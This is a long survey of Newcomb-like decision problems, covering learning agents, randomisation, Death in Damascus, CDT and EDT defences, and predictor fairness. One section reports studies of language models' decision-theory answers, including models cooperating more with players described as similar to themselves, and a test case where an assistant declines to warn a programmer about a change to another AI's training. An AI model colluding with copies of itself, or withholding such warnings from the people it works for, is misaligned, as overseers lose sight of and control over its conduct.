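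Some learners never settle on a policy. In a version of Death in Damascus, surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0, and Death visits each city with the same probability as the agent. Suppose the learner chooses Damascus 95% of the time. Damascus then yields 0.5 on average and Aleppo yields 9.5, so the learner eventually switches to Aleppo. Death then visits Aleppo more often, and Damascus looks better again. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. ε-greedy learners, a common type, can't converge to that policy because they always strongly favor whichever act currently looks best.

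A learner that shifts its choices more smoothly can settle on an even split if it becomes decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts where this doesn't work. Its only ratifiable policy chooses each act a third of the time, and a learner close to that policy tends to move away from it. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −10, their simulated learners went through longer and longer cycles, though the researchers couldn't prove that this would continue forever.

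One alternative is to estimate the value of whole policies. A learner that compared long trials of "always take one box" and "always take both" would find that they yield rewards of 10 and 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners of this kind usually converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. They haven't shown that the approach would be practical in large environments, where there are far more policies than acts.

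### How language models answer

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems for language models. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that models that reasoned better about decision theory were more likely to take one box, as were models that did better on general tests. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, the current question set, DTBench, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's own attitudes.

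Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 also found that more capable models were more favorable to EDT. *Every major LLM* describes an informal test from early 2026 in which the models took one box in Newcomb's problem but chose to smoke in the smoking lesion. That combination fits FDT, or EDT with the tickle defense. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked which theory they preferred.

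Answers to some questions about attitudes are hard to interpret. In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Emery Cooper gives an example in which an AI assistant notices that a program will teach another AI to behave more as CDT recommends. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which the test counts as a CDT answer. But someone who rejects CDT could also think no warning is required.

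Even clear answers from language models are weak evidence about which theory is correct. Agreement among the better reasoners would be some reason to take their view seriously if many reasoners had studied the problem independently. But language models learn from overlapping collections of text that include these arguments, so a hundred identical answers may reflect the same few sources.

Training can also change a model's opinion without giving it a new argument. After Kimi K2.6 was released, researchers gave it further reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas against a twin, and it became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. One might expect a shift in this direction from Bell and colleagues' theorem, because defecting is the only ratifiable policy in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who follows the same policy. But the theorem is about acts, and doesn't explain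 why the model's stated opinion changed too.

The answers are more useful for predicting how models will treat one another. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%. Each model played ten times at each level. Six models always defected at 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and began to cooperate every time somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten trials, but never at 100%.

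Many of the models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. They also had to decide what the other player would do otherwise. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If a player who doesn't copy you always defects, cooperating is better once the score is above 1/3. If that player always does the opposite of what you do, the score must be above 5/7. Two models could therefore both reason as EDT recommends but make different choices at a score of 50%.

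Some of the cooperation is harder to explain this way. Three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, defected when nobody mentioned similarity, yet sometimes cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues suggest that merely being told their similarity had been assessed may have affected the models' choices.

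## Whether the agent can randomise unseen

How much an agent can gain by choosing at random depends heavily on what its opponent knows. The opponent may know only the agent's method of choosing, may also know the probabilities the method uses, or may see the result of the draw before moving. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knew how often a learner would take one box but not what it would do in any given round.

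Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, illustrates the problem with a penalty kick in soccer. This is a version of *matching pennies*, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker chooses, and the kicker wants to shoot to the side the goalkeeper doesn't choose. Suppose the kicker scores if and only if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. The table shows the chance of scoring.

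| What the goalkeeper knows | Kicker alternates left and right | Kicker goes left with probability 0.7 | Kicker tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method | 0 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The method and its probabilities | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The result of the draw | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the goalkeeper knows that the kicker goes left with probability *q*, he dives toward the likelier side, and the kicker scores with a probability equal to the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. This probability is highest when *q* is 1/2. A kicker who tosses a fair coin can therefore tell the goalkeeper everything except how the coin landed without lowering his chance of scoring. But he has only an even chance against any goalkeeper, even one who always dives left.

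Whether a draw is unseen depends on where it comes from. A computer usually produces "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number called a seed. A goalkeeper who has the program and the seed can work out every kick in advance, as if he had seen the draw.

Randomizing doesn't help against the threshold adversary, because he hears the actual forecast. Foster and Vohra's randomized forecasts stay calibrated because their opponent knows only the probability of each forecast. Even against that weaker opponent, randomizing doesn't reduce Brier loss. A forecaster who announces 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin has an expected loss of 0.5 whatever happens, while one who always announces 1/2 loses 0.25.

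### Randomness without an opponent

Many Bayesians think that randomizing is never strictly better than choosing. Suppose a penalty kicker has credence 0.6 that the goalkeeper will dive right. Shooting left then scores with probability 0.6, shooting right with probability 0.4, and tossing a coin to decide with probability 0.5. The value of a random choice is a weighted average of the values of the options it selects from, so it can't exceed the best of them.

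Icard points out that the argument assumes the other player's move doesn't depend causally on the agent's choice of probabilities. This assumption fails if the goalkeeper learns the kicker's probabilities and responds to them. A kicker may also have no time to form a sensible credence about the goalkeeper, in which case the coin may be the best option they have found.

Yudkowsky's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) examines a case where randomizing seems to help even without an opponent. The algorithm takes a weighted vote among *n* experts on a series of yes-or-no questions, and halves an expert's weight after each mistake. If the best expert makes *m* mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes. A version that picks its answer at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, makes at most 1.39m + 2 ln n mistakes on average. With 1,000 experts, the best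 of whom makes 100 mistakes, the two limits are about 265 and 153.

Yudkowsky argued that the randomized vote has the better limit because the proofs assume an imaginary opponent who can't see its random draws. The worst case for the ordinary vote is a series of questions on which a slim majority of the weight is repeatedly wrong, as if the opponent had chosen the questions to fool it. If he had a copy of the random numbers, the better limit would no longer hold. Yudkowsky predicted that the ordinary vote would do better than the randomized one on most real problems, where nobody is trying to fool it, provided some of the experts are better than chance. One reader simulated experts who made independent errors and found that it did.

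The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments. He agreed that if we fix the probability of each possible problem, some deterministic method does at least as well as any randomized one. But he said that computer scientists study the worst case because they don't presume to know those probabilities, not because they think the environment is malicious.

In one of his examples, a quarter of the digits in a string are 1s and the rest are 0s, all the 1s are in the same half, and the task is to find out which half. With 1,000 digits, any deterministic method may have to check 251 of them, because the first 250 it checks could all be 0s. Checking digits in a random order finds a 1 after about four checks on average, whatever the string.

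Yudkowsky didn't dispute the mathematics. He wanted people to replace "worst case" with a description of an opponent who can read everything in your mind except the random bits. *Can Noise Have Power* quotes a commenter who summarized his position by saying that randomness, like poison, can benefit you only if you use it on others.

Another reader thought this missed why programmers randomize. Real data often contain patterns, and a simple fixed method may happen to fit them badly. Someone who knew the patterns could design a better fixed method, but a random order avoids most of these bad fits without that knowledge.

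Icard shows that randomizing can also help an agent with a limited memory, even if the agent knows all the probabilities and can reason perfectly. Suppose a driver will pass 35 stop signs. Skipping a sign carries a 0.1 chance of a ticket that costs 20. Stopping *K* times costs 1.1 to the power *K*, because each extra stop does more damage to the car. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three signs, for an expected cost of 27.1. A driver who can't remember how many signs they have passed can't carry out this plan. Always stopping costs 28.1 and never stopping costs 70 on average, but skipping each sign with probability 0.1 costs 27.4 on average. No one is trying to predict this driver, so Yudkowsky's explanation doesn't cover the case.

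### A taste for surprise

Economists have found that people sometimes prefer a random mixture of two options to either option alone. Ordinary expected utility can't explain this, because it always values a mixture at an average of the two options' values. In *Randomization, Surprise, and Adversarial Forecasters*, Corrao, Fudenberg and colleagues (2026) explain the preference by imagining an opponent who tries to forecast what will happen to the agent. The opponent knows the probabilities the agent has chosen but not the result of the draw, and the agent enjoys surprising him.

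In their model, the agent chooses a *lottery* *F*, which assigns a probability to each outcome *x*. The opponent picks the forecast *y* with the smallest expected error. The lottery is worth

V(F) = E[v(x)] + min E[σ(x, y)],

where E is the average over the lottery's outcomes, *v* is how much the agent values an outcome in itself, σ is the forecast error, and the minimum is over all possible forecasts.

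Suppose a sports fan could set the probability *p* that their team wins. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the forecast error is γ times the squared distance between the forecast and the result, where γ measures how much the fan likes surprise. The opponent's best forecast is the average result, 2p − 1, so the match is worth

V(p) = 2p − 1 + 4γp(1 − p).

If γ is 1, a certain win is worth 1, but a 0.75 chance of winning is worth 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, which is the most the fan can get. When γ is above 1/2, the best probability of winning is 1/2 + 1/(4γ), so a fan with a stronger taste for surprise prefers a closer match. When γ is 1/2 or less, the fan prefers a certain win.

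For any fixed forecast by the opponent, the match's value is an ordinary average, so its graph against *p* is a straight line. The opponent always chooses the forecast that puts the fan on the lowest of these lines. A curve made from the lowest of many straight lines can bend downward but never upward, so a mixture of two lotteries is worth at least as much as the average of the two. If the curve bends between two equally good lotteries, the fan does better by randomising between them than by choosing either.

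At the best probability, the fan values a win and a loss equally once the forecast is fixed. With γ equal to 1 and *p* equal to 0.75, the opponent forecasts 0.5, so a win is worth 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 and a loss is worth −1 + 1.5² = 1.25. Corrao and colleagues prove more generally that a lottery is optimal exactly when no other available lottery would be better against the forecast it produces.

The main theorem identifies which preferences fit the model. For each lottery, there must be an ordinary expected utility function that equals the agent's valuation at that lottery and is never below it at any other, and this function must change continuously as the lottery changes. Any agent whose preferences meet this condition behaves as if they were trying to surprise a forecaster.

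Such agents can respond oddly to new options. Suppose γ is 1 and an agent can receive −1, 0 or any random mixture of them. The agent chooses 0 for certain. If 1 also becomes available, the best lottery gives 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 with probability 1/4, so the agent now risks getting −1, which it had avoided entirely before.

This opponent is a way to describe a taste, and he never takes anything from the agent. The kicker's situation is different, because the goalkeeper is real and the kicker only wants to score. But the kicker's chance of scoring against a goalkeeper who knows *q* also comes from a minimum over the opponent's moves, and it rises to a peak at 1/2. (The peak is a sharp corner, so the theorem's continuity condition excludes it.)

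### Buying a coin in Damascus

The man in Death in Damascus has the kicker's problem with more at stake. Suppose the two cities are equally attractive, survival is worth 10 and death 0, and Death predicts deliberate choices with 99% accuracy. If the man deliberately picks a city, he survives with probability 0.01. If he lets a fair coin decide, and Death can't foresee how it will land, he survives with probability 0.5. His chance is the same even if Death knows in advance that he will toss the coin.

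According to a summary of Yudkowsky's earlier post *Worse Than Random*, a system that improves when someone adds randomness must have been doing worse than random before, and someone who recognizes this ought to be able to find a better method without randomness. The first claim is true of the man here, but the second isn't, because Death would predict any non-random method he chose.

In his 2014 paper "Dicing with Death", Arif Ahmed has a merchant offer the traveler such a coin for a small fee. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out why a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) won't buy it. Let *a* be her credence that Death is in Aleppo and *d* the fee. Her options are worth

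- stay in Damascus: 10a
- go to Aleppo: 10(1 − a)
- buy the coin toss: 5 − d.

With even credences, she values each city at 5, half the value of survival, so she won't pay even a cent for the coin. Whatever her credences, the values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one city is worth 5 or more, and the coin is never the best option. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), each city is worth only 0.1, so she would buy the coin for any fee below 4.9.

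If the coin were free, CDT would permit her to toss it. If she is certain she will toss it, she should think Death is equally likely to be in either city, so all three options are worth 5 and she has no reason to change her mind. Icard notes that William Harper, a defender of CDT, argued in 1986 that randomizing can be rational in this problem. This solution no longer works if the coin carries any fee, however small.

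Another bet shows how an agent who values both cities at 5 can lose money. In *Death in Damascus*, an online article, a CDT agent can buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives. If she chooses a city and decides about the ticket at the same moment, with even credences, she thinks the ticket is worth $5.50 and buys it. Afterward she realizes that Death, who in this version is never wrong, will be waiting for her. She then considers the ticket worthless and will sell it back for a cent. If she had chosen the city by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict, the ticket really would have been worth $5.50.

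*Cheating Death in Damascus* concludes from Ahmed's case that CDT considers too few ways the world might depend on a decision. Functional decision theory is meant to fill this gap.

### How causal decision theorists reply

A blog post that shares its title with Ahmed's paper, *Dicing with death*, defends CDT by looking at what happens when deliberation ends in a tie. Something must then break the tie. If the traveler can't predict how it will break, it works like a coin in her own head, and the merchant's coin is useful only if Death can foresee the mental one. The post compares average results when Death is never wrong about anything he can predict:

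| What Death can predict | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin but not the tie-break | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break but not the coin | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two cases and EDT in the third, which is Ahmed's. But in this comparison, only followers of CDT can use the mental coin. If a follower of EDT could also leave the decision to an unpredictable tie-break, she would expect 5 from it and would choose it in the first two cases.

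On Ahmed's own case, the post replies that CDT doesn't recommend staying undecided. If Death can predict the tie-break, an undecided agent will certainly die, so both cities and the coin look better than staying undecided. But no choice is stable, because as soon as she leans toward one city, the other looks better, and if she is certain to buy the coin, she would do better to save the fee and go straight to a city. The post admits that this is "a little awkward", but argues that if no option is rational, the problems with choosing either city don't show that buying the coin is rational.

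To make the coin look less obviously right, the post replaces the small fee with the loss of both arms. Someone who is sure she will toss the coin should expect that going straight to Aleppo would give her the same even chance with her arms intact. This fairly describes how things look to her at that moment, but she can't act on it, because if she goes straight to Aleppo, Death will have foreseen it.

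The post also suggests that CDT could add a rule for cases where nothing is stable, such as choosing the state with the highest value for someone who is in it. That rule selects buying the coin, which has a value of 5 − *d*. But this rule uses the fact that Death's location varies with her decision, so it gives up much of what separates CDT from EDT.

Lu objects that Ahmed needs to explain how Death can foresee every human choice but not one coin toss. Once we have an explanation, Lu argues, it is no longer clear that the traveler should buy the coin, and CDT's defenders can reasonably accept the theory's answer. But one explanation seems simple enough. Death could predict the traveler's choices by studying their brain closely, but have no information about a radioactive atom that determines how the coin lands.

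### Predictors who penalize randomizing

Newcomb's problem is usually stated so that randomising doesn't help the chooser. In the version Gardner printed, the predictor leaves the closed box empty if he expects the chooser to rely on a random event. Nozick's examples include tossing a coin and letting the decision depend on whether the next object you see is blue.

Without this rule, an agent might exploit the predictor. Suppose he fills the closed box whenever he thinks the agent is more likely than not to take only that box. An agent who takes one box with probability 0.51 and both with probability 0.49 will always find it full and receive $1,000,490 on average, which is $490 more than someone who always takes one box would get. The predictor will be wrong almost half the time.

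Under the rule, tossing a coin is a bad idea. If the predictor foresees the toss, even if he can't tell how the coin will land, the agent gets $1,000 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of $500.

Some of the *Scientific American* readers who planned to settle on one box before the prediction also hoped to fool the predictor without a coin, by changing their minds at the last minute. Nozick replied that they underestimated the predictor. A planned change of mind is part of the method, so a predictor who knows the method can foresee it.

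The same result is possible without a special penalty for randomising. Suppose the predictor fills the closed box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking only that box, as he did for Bell and colleagues' learners. Each percentage point of probability that the agent shifts from taking one box to taking both then costs $10,000 on average and brings in $10, so the agent does best by always taking only the closed box.

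Both rules remove the incentive to randomise, but CDT still recommends taking both boxes and EDT still recommends taking one. The penalty does little harm in Newcomb's problem because neither recommendation depends on randomising.

In Death in Damascus, a similar rule would take away the traveler's only good chance of survival. Death can't be in both cities, so he would need another way to punish people who toss coins, such as sending an assistant to the second city whenever he foresees a toss. EDT and CDT would then agree that buying the coin is pointless, but only because the rule would remove the benefit of tossing it, which Ahmed's question depends on.

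## Whether losing to a predictor counts against a theory

Followers of CDT usually leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000, and followers of EDT with $1,000,000. This looks like evidence against CDT, but only if the problem describes a situation that makes sense, which several writers have denied.

### Doubts about the problem itself

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, compares the problem to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase that keeps climbing and ends where it began, a comparison he takes from Richard Jeffrey. He thinks the predictor (a "demon" in his version) only reflects the chooser's own decision, so that the chooser is really playing a game against themselves. He finds a contradiction in two statements:

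- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Together, these imply that I choose the opposite of what I choose. Slezak compares this to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") and concludes that neither taking one box nor taking both is the right choice.

The two statements contradict each other, but Newcomb's problem contains only the second. The first describes someone trying to outwit the demon. Taking one box, as the demon foresaw, creates no paradox, and neither does taking both. Slezak's demon is right only 95% of the time, so someone trying to outwit it would sometimes succeed. His argument shows that nobody can reliably fool a reliable predictor, but not what a person should choose.

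Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the story mixes up two games. In the first, the predictor controls how likely each prediction is given each act, and you control how likely you are to perform each act, so you should take one box. In the second, the predictor controls how likely each prediction is, and you control how likely each act is whatever the prediction, so you should take both boxes.

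Wolpert and Benford prove that you can't play both games at once. Suppose you take both boxes with probability 3/4 regardless of the prediction, and the predictor expects one box with probability *g*. He is then right in a fraction *g* of the cases where you take one box and 1 − *g* of the cases where you take both. These two accuracies add up to 1, so they can't both be above 1/2. The same conflict arises for any predictor with some skill, so they consider his exact accuracy irrelevant.

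*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) replies that the second game leaves out the predictor's skill, which is the point of the problem. Causal decision theorists don't need that game, because they assume only that the act doesn't cause the prediction.

In 2018 the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez examined real situations that others had proposed as Newcomb problems and argued that none qualified. In a passage that Neal quotes, Bermúdez challenged anyone who disagreed to describe a complete case and explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires.

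### How a predictor could become accurate

To meet this challenge, Neal imagines a predictor who sorts people into categories using facts such as their height, where they were born and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always predicts the more common choice in a person's category, he predicts correctly for 73% of the people who take one box and 89% of those who take both. He can raise the first figure and lower the second until both are 77% by predicting one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one.

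The predictor needs to know what people choose when they believe the game is real, and Neal's predictor finds out by lying to them. He tells a first group that he is, say, 80% accurate, watches what they choose and calculates how accurate he could have been. If the answer is lower, he tells a new group a lower figure, and he repeats this until he can achieve the accuracy he claims. Like a self-consistent forecast, the final claim must remain true after people have heard it and responded. Neal admits that there might be no such figure high enough to make EDT and CDT disagree, but he thinks there probably is one.

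A 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which Neal discusses, gives this some support. They told 40 people that a computer program had used their earlier answers to predict whether they would take one box or two. The program didn't exist, and 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that could have predicted about 70% of the choices from those earlier answers. They had fitted the rule to the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse with others, but an accuracy only a little over 50% would be enough to make the theories disagree.

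What a participant should believe depends on what they know about the predictor's method. This table uses the two categories above.

| What the participant knows | Chance the closed box is full if they take only that box | Chance it is full if they take both |
|---|---|---|
| Not which category they are in | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| That they are in the larger category, and how the predictor treats it | 0.139 | 0.139 |

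In the first row, taking one box is evidence of belonging to the smaller category, so EDT values taking one box at $770,000 and taking both at $231,000. In the second row, the participant already knows everything the choice could reveal about the prediction, so EDT recommends taking both.

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves a similar result for a predictor who tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to fill the box. The chance that he fills it equals his credence that the player will take one box. The player expects to do better by taking both boxes if she thinks the predictor knows no more than she does about how she will decide, and by taking one if she thinks he knows almost everything about it.

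Real participants also know many things about themselves that the predictor doesn't, such as whether they got a headache while thinking about the boxes. In one of Neal's examples of how much this could matter, the predictor's overall accuracy is 0.7, but a participant with a trait that only 20% of people share should think the predictor has a 0.56 chance of being right about them. That is still high enough for EDT to recommend taking one box.

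Neal therefore has a good answer to Bermúdez. Neal's scheme would be expensive and dishonest, but it doesn't need a supernatural being or future technology. He thinks its participants should take both boxes. To make this more convincing, he describes a simpler predictor who fills the closed box for everyone if most people would take one box, and for no one otherwise. Taking one box is still evidence that the box is full, but it is easier to see that one person's choice doesn't affect what is in it.

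Neal argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating a participant's thoughts in detail. A participant then couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation, so their choice might cause the predictor to fill the box. Neal therefore thinks CDT would recommend taking only that box.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box often ask people who take both, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Both groups can calculate the average payoffs beforehand, so followers of causal decision theory (CDT), who take both boxes, can't claim to be surprised that they earn less on average.

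The standard reply is that the predictor offered more to the people who took one box. Almost all of them could choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while almost everyone who took both could choose between nothing and $1,000. Taking both boxes was worth $1,000 more in each group. Slezak quotes Gibbard and Harper's version of this reply, which says that if a good predictor "rewards predicted irrationality richly, the irrationality will be richly rewarded." He objects that if irrationality pays so well, it must be rational. But the predictor pays according to his prediction, and he has already put the money in the box or left it out by the time of the choice.

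A difference in average wealth between one-boxers and two-boxers can't settle the dispute by itself. In the smoking lesion example, non-smokers live longer, and Neal imagines a non-smoker asking a smoker, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can answer that the lesion is to blame. Similarly, if a predictor uses only height and place of birth, a two-boxer can blame those for the difference in wealth, since switching to one box wouldn't change either.

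Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, suggests treating the question as an experiment. If the experiment varied people's acts while holding the predictions fixed, taking both boxes would earn $1,000 more. If, like Sjölander's, it varied people's decision theories before the predictor examined them, theories that recommend taking one box would do better, provided the predictor could detect the difference. Greene thinks people disagree about Newcomb's problem largely because they have different experiments in mind.

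Greene favors judging theories by their results, as a drug company judges its medicines. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people win a prize if, without consulting each other, they both say "heads" or both say "tails". Traditional game theory gives them no reason to prefer either word, and they win half the time if they choose at random. Most people say "heads", so they win much more often. Schelling argued that the best rule people can find for such a game is rational, however they justify it.

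But comparing people who follow different decision theories doesn't favor EDT overall. When both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT take both, so they usually end up with $1,000, just like followers of CDT. An advocate of EDT who appeals to wealth in the ordinary problem has to explain why wealth stops mattering when the boxes are transparent.

Causal decision theorists can accept all these results. To refute their theory, Greene also needs the premise that a theory is rational if it is useful to have, which they deny.

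### Newcomb University

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) tests both sides with a short play. In the first scene, Professor Causey shows a potential donor around his building and keeps sticking his finger into electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches, predicts whether they will touch it and chooses a program accordingly.

| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
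|---|---|---|
| Touch it | A shock | A pleasant melody |
| Don't touch it | A slightly worse shock | Nothing |

Touching is better in each column, so Causey touches every outlet he passes. He has never heard the melody. The children and cats who wander through the building mostly ignore the outlets and don't get shocked.

Causey can give the standard reply that his only options were a shock and a worse shock, while the cats could choose between nothing and a melody. But he can say this after every shock, so no record of losses could count against his policy. Elga points out that a causal decision theorist can also criticize Causey for not leaving the building or training himself to ignore the outlets, while still holding that he is right to touch them as long as he hasn't changed.

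In the second scene, Professor Evidentia, who follows EDT, points a stun gun at the donor. A week earlier, a device predicted whether she would shock the donor today. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave the donor 20 shocks. Evidentia wants to fire because firing would be good evidence that the donor didn't get those 20 shocks. The donor remembers whether they happened and tries to tell her, but Evidentia covers her ears. Either answer would make another shock seem pointless, so if she were someone who listened, the device would have predicted that she wouldn't fire.

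The donor thinks both professors are irrational. Elga replies that the two situations have the same structure, and that almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both professors are irrational. He suspects that details of the stories mislead us about at least one of them. For example, we may doubt that Causey's outlets are special. If getting a shock is ten times as bad as touching a special outlet is good, then under CDT he should stop once his credence that an outlet is ordinary is above 1/11.

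The play makes the standard reply look strange but doesn't refute it. If an outlet has predicted a touch, Causey has no harmless option left.

### A bet that a follower of CDT expects to regret

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a bet that a buyer can decline without losing money. A seller offers him two boxes for $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

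| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He will buy box 1 | Empty | $3 |
| He will buy box 2 | $3 | Empty |
| He will buy neither | $3 | $3 |

Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of holding the $3, so he loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1). EDT recommends buying neither box.

Under CDT, he holds the contents fixed and uses his credences about the prediction. Let p₁ be his credence that she predicted box 1, p₂ that she predicted box 2 and p₀ that she predicted neither. The chances that the boxes hold money are then

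- box 1: p₀ + p₂
- box 2: p₀ + p₁.

The three credences add up to 1, so these two chances add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. The agent expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so CDT recommends buying a box.

Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box he bought is probably empty. Thinking longer beforehand wouldn't have helped. As in Death in Damascus, leaning toward one option makes the other look better. When the boxes look equally good, each seems to offer a gain of at least $0.50. If he leans toward buying neither, he concludes that both are probably full.

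The standard reply doesn't work here because the buyer, unlike Causey, could have avoided any loss by declining to buy, whatever the seller had predicted. He can still say that one of the boxes was probably a bargain, but he knew he would probably buy the wrong one.

The seller can also make the buyer's loss certain. Suppose she makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He loses $0.20, though he could have kept his money by refusing both offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a Dutch book against CDT.

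### Defenses of CDT

If the buyer has to choose deliberately, the seller only needs to predict him better than chance, which weakens a defender's objection that no one could predict him well enough. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in a box instead of $3. A follower of CDT still thinks at least one box is worth a cent more than its price, but he loses about a cent on average. People are often predictable in such games. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that has reportedly played 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61% more often than it lost. The buyer could avoid the expected loss by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, but CDT doesn't require this, and she could empty both boxes if she saw him toss it.

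Another defense is that CDT isn't meant for such cases, so losing in them doesn't count against it. This would be awkward for its defenders to say, because the bet closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which they use to show what is distinctive about the theory.

Defenders of CDT could instead accept the losses. In reply to the Monday offer, they can point out that CDT's advice also changes over time in Newcomb's problem, as EDT's does when the boxes are transparent. But in those cases the advice changes after the predictor makes the prediction or the agent sees the money. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer disagrees with himself only because on Monday he treats Tuesday's choice as something to predict, and on Tuesday as something to decide.

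Other defenders might change the theory. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help, because none of the three options is ratifiable. They could instead have the buyer follow the plan he would have chosen before the first decision, which would stop him from paying on Monday. But if there were no Monday offer, he would still buy a box.

Such a rule can also make unrelated decisions matter. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans their brain on Friday, and they face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On one version of the rule, they should take one box because they made the peppermint decision before the scan. If they hadn't faced that decision, their first decision would have come after the scan, and they should take both boxes.

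A more promising change is to let the buyer consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected payoff under any of them. Box 1 is probably empty under one set and box 2 is probably empty under another, so he declines to buy either. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The disadvantage is that planning for the worst case can make him too cautious.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the bet a "devastating counterexample" to the usual form of CDT. It is certainly harder to explain away than Newcomb's problem, because the buyer could have declined and lost nothing. But it won't persuade someone who thinks a choice is rational whenever it looks best given the chooser's credences at that moment.

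### What makes a problem unfair

No decision theory does best in every possible problem. Someone could pay $1,000,000 to every follower of EDT and nothing to followers of CDT, whatever they choose. Someone else could do the reverse. We would learn nothing about a theory's advice from either loss, because no choice would have changed the payment.

One might propose that a problem is unfair only if, like these, it has an opponent who punishes the theory itself. Punishing an act, or a prediction of that act, would be fair, since anyone who would act the same way gets the same treatment. Newcomb's problem and the seller's bet would then be fair tests.

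It can be hard to tell whether a predictor foresees acts or detects theories. Suppose 99% of people who follow CDT take both boxes, and almost everyone else takes one. A predictor who left the opaque box empty for anyone he recognized as a follower of CDT would have a record much like that of a predictor who foresees acts. To distinguish them, we would need to observe unusual people, such as a follower of CDT who takes one box to keep a promise to a friend. A predictor who foresees acts would fill this person's box, but one who detects theories would leave it empty. Neal's predictor neither foresees acts nor detects theories, because he rewards or punishes people for belonging to a category.

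An opponent can also target one method while giving every forecaster the same test. For example, the proposal would count the sequence in Putnam's diagonal argument as a fair test because it is the same for every forecaster, even though Putnam chose it to make one method fail.

The threshold adversary punishes forecasts and responds only to the number he hears, so the proposal counts him as fair too. Yet nobody can get a Brier loss below 0.25 against him, so it would be unreasonable to criticize a forecaster for that loss. It would be reasonable to criticize a loss of 1 from someone who knows the rule, wants a low loss and still announces 0 every time. Whether a loss counts against a method therefore depends on what other methods could have achieved, as well as on what the opponent punishes.

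### Decisions an agent must expect to be bad

Hoang's main theorem describes a problem in which a predictor uses an agent's forecast of its own choice against it. Suppose Alice must choose one of two boxes, and her credence is 0.6 that she will choose box 1 and 0.4 that she will choose box 2. A predictor who knows these credences puts a prize in the box she thinks she is less likely to choose, which is box 2. Alice knows his rule, so she can work out where the prize is. But by her own credences, there is a 60% chance that she will choose the empty box. If working this out had made her think she was more likely to choose box 2 than box 1, and the predictor had known that, he would have put the prize in box 1.

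The same method works with any number of boxes. If there are *n* boxes, Alice's credences about which one she will choose add up to 1, so she gives at least one box a credence of 1/*n* or less. The predictor puts the prize in the first such box. Alice must therefore give a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* to missing the prize, which is 90% if there are ten boxes. Hoang assumes that she gives some chance to choosing each box, because otherwise she couldn't calculate what to expect from choosing it.

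The theorem limits what Alice can expect, but she can still win. If she calculates where the prize is and takes that box, she gets it. She could even do this in every round, but with two boxes she would then have given each choice she made a credence of at most 1/2, so she would have forecast her own choices poorly.

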